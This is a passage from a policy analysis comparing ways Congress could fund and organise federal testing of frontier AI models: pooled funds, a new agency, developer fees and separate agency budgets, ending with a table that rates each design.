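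Appropriators already fund individual agencies' AI security work this way. The Senate's fiscal 2027 Homeland Security proposal would give CISA at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests that help civilian agencies protect their systems. The money could improve those agencies' defences, but CISA would not be required to coordinate this work with the 30-day test.

### A pooled fund

None of the main bills of 2026 appears to include a pooled fund for AI testing, but Congress could model one on the CFIUS Fund. It could appropriate $12 million in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill and let the Commerce Secretary transfer $4.8 million to the NSA and $3.6 million to the Energy Department. The remaining $3.6 million would stay with CAISSI.

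One bill would provide the money, but its subcommittees would have a reason to object because $8.4 million of their own spending ceiling would go to agencies that other subcommittees normally fund. A larger lead agency would create the same problem, since CAISSI would buy the same help.

The Secretary would have to make the transfers early in the fiscal year. If Congress required 30 days' notice before each one, as it did for the Global Security Contingency Fund, the notice period alone would last as long as the test. The Secretary could also keep most of the money at Commerce. Fixing the shares in law would prevent this, but the nuclear laboratory would then get its share even in a year when the new models mainly raised concerns about cyber attacks.

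Late appropriations would matter less if the fund's money did not expire. With $3 million left over from the previous year, the agencies could in principle pay for three tests during a stopgap or shutdown. But the fund would have to cover salaries as well as equipment and computing, because an NSA specialist paid from a lapsed Defense appropriation could not keep working even if the fund covered her equipment.

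### A new single agency

A new agency could employ the general evaluators and the cyber specialists itself. On 1 December its head could assign their two parts of the test without negotiating with another department. But the agency would have trouble duplicating an Energy Department laboratory's knowledge of nuclear weapons, so it would probably still buy the third part from the laboratory.

Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would partly implement this design. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations that assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary would be the only federal official who could suspend or restrict a model because it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

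A temporary suspension would last 45 days, and the Secretary would then need a written finding to continue it. If Commerce imposed a suspension on the first day of a shutdown like the 43-day one in 2025, furloughed staff might return with only two days left to prepare the finding. The department would probably keep a few people at work for such an emergency, but they might need help from furloughed experts.

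Congress could instead build the agency from existing offices. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move CAISSI out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, which could include a new agency.

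A stopgap funding bill would delay a new agency more than any other design, because the agency would have no funding from the previous year to continue. After its first appropriation, it would still have to find secure workspace and obtain clearances for its staff. Moving existing offices would be quicker, since their staff could continue their current work if Congress let their funding move with them.

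The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, and it would override only state laws that are less strict.

### Fees paid by developers

The FRONTIER Act also includes a registration fee. Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register with the Under Secretary each year. The fees would cover the cost of running the register, which is a small part of oversight, but not the cost of the test in the example.

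Congress could extend the fee to testing. If six developers shared the $12 million cost of 12 tests equally, each would pay $2 million a year. For a company that has spent $1 billion over three years, the fee would add about 0.6% to its average annual spending of $333 million. The act's penalty for not paying is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If the six companies instead had to support a $100 million centre, each would owe $16.7 million, which is more than the annual penalty, so Congress would probably need a larger one.

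The fee clause does not authorise the Under Secretary to spend the money. Unless another law does, the fees would go to the Treasury and the office would still depend on its normal appropriation. If the office had that authority, it could spend previously collected fees during a shutdown, but appropriators would probably still set an annual limit. A stopgap funding law would normally hold spending near the previous year's amount, even if more companies had paid fees.

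In the example, the fee would have to reach all three agencies. CAISI could collect the $1 million and order the other parts of the test from the other two agencies, or Congress could put the fees in a pooled fund. Revenue from a charge for each test would rise with the number of new models, but a flat annual fee would let the agencies hire staff before the models arrived.

Developers could also pay private assessors directly. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft bill with a similar system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would let companies pay registered evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours,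 and the department could then ask a judge to stop the model.

Private assessors could keep working through a shutdown because they would not rely on appropriations. But Commerce would still need staff to license them and read their reports. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Private assessors could do much of CAISSI's part of the 30-day test, but the NSA and the laboratory would still need public money for the rest. A company could also favour assessors who had been easy on its earlier models, even if the contract did not reward a particular result.

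### Dispersed or concentrated budgets

Separate budgets keep the tests close to people who already know the dangers, such as the NSA's cyber specialists and the Energy laboratories' nuclear scientists. Other regulators can use the findings in their own industries. Obernolte has described CAISSI's work as a "regulatory toolbox" for them, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He also thought it unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency.

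CAISSI could pay for the time of NSA specialists, who would remain at the NSA. But a $400,000 order would mean little to such a large agency, and its managers might refuse it when they were busy. The NSA would have a stronger reason to take part if it had its own budget line for the work and a legal duty to help.

Separate budgets also avoid a single point of failure. If Congress had put all frontier AI testing in the Homeland Security bill for fiscal 2026, the 76-day lapse that affected CISA would have stopped most of it. But the 30-day test requires funding for all three of its parts. If each bill independently had a 90% chance of funding its part, all three would be funded 73% of the time, compared with 90% for a single bill.

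Having several committees oversee the work makes it harder for one agency to hide a problem. If the Commerce Department withheld a bad result, members who oversee the NSA or the Energy Department could ask those agencies what they had found. But each committee can assume that another one is responsible, and new laws take longer when many committees have jurisdiction over them.

The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Most of it was split into 11 bills to avoid this. By mid-September none of those bills had reached the House floor, although Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees.

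Supporters of a single agency can cite the 30-day limit. One agency head with one budget could start the test on the first day and move staff to whichever part had fallen behind. Congress would also know whom to question if the agency missed a serious danger. If three agencies shared the work, each could finish its own part and blame the others for a late report.

A single official can make decisions quickly, but testing still requires enough qualified people. Concentrating authority would also give the White House more control over the results. If CAISSI had been the only agency testing models when the administration stopped its public reports, no other agency would have had independent findings to give Congress.

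Some committee leaders would probably resist concentration too. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming House chairs were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Such a committee would not necessarily control any money, so appropriators would have more to lose from a plan that moved parts of their budgets to another bill.

A larger CAISSI with orders signed in advance would need the least new legislation for the 30-day test. Separate budget lines would better suit work that each agency can use on its own, such as the NSA's cyber tests. A new agency would be easier to justify if Congress also gave it legal powers over developers, since CAISSI can already run voluntary tests.

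The final table compares the designs. "P" marks a rating based on earlier programmes, and "I" marks an inference. Independence means freedom from pressure by both developers and the White House.

| Design | Legal authority needed | Exposure to late bills | Speed with a new model | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger lead agency | Low: existing law allows orders between agencies (P) | Medium: one bill pays, but a stopgap delays any increase (P) | High if it signs the orders in advance (I) | Medium: developers do not pay, but the White House can direct it (I) |
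| Separate lines under a common plan | Low for each agency's own work; a shared office needs a statute (P) | High: three bills must pass (P) | High if all three have money, otherwise low (I) | Medium to high: several agencies have their own findings (I) |
| Pooled fund | High: a statute must create the fund and allow transfers (P) | Low with money that does not expire, otherwise medium (P) | Medium, or low if each transfer needs approval (P) | Medium: the official who divides the money has influence over the others (I) |
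| New single agency | High: a statute must create it and give it powers (I) | High in its first year, then medium (I) | Low at first, then high (I) | Depends on whether the law protects its head from dismissal (I) |
| Fees paid by developers | High: a statute must allow the agency to charge and spend (P) | Medium: collected fees can help, but Congress usually limits spending (P) | High if fees support permanent staff (I) | Medium with a compulsory fee, lower if developers choose their assessors (I) |
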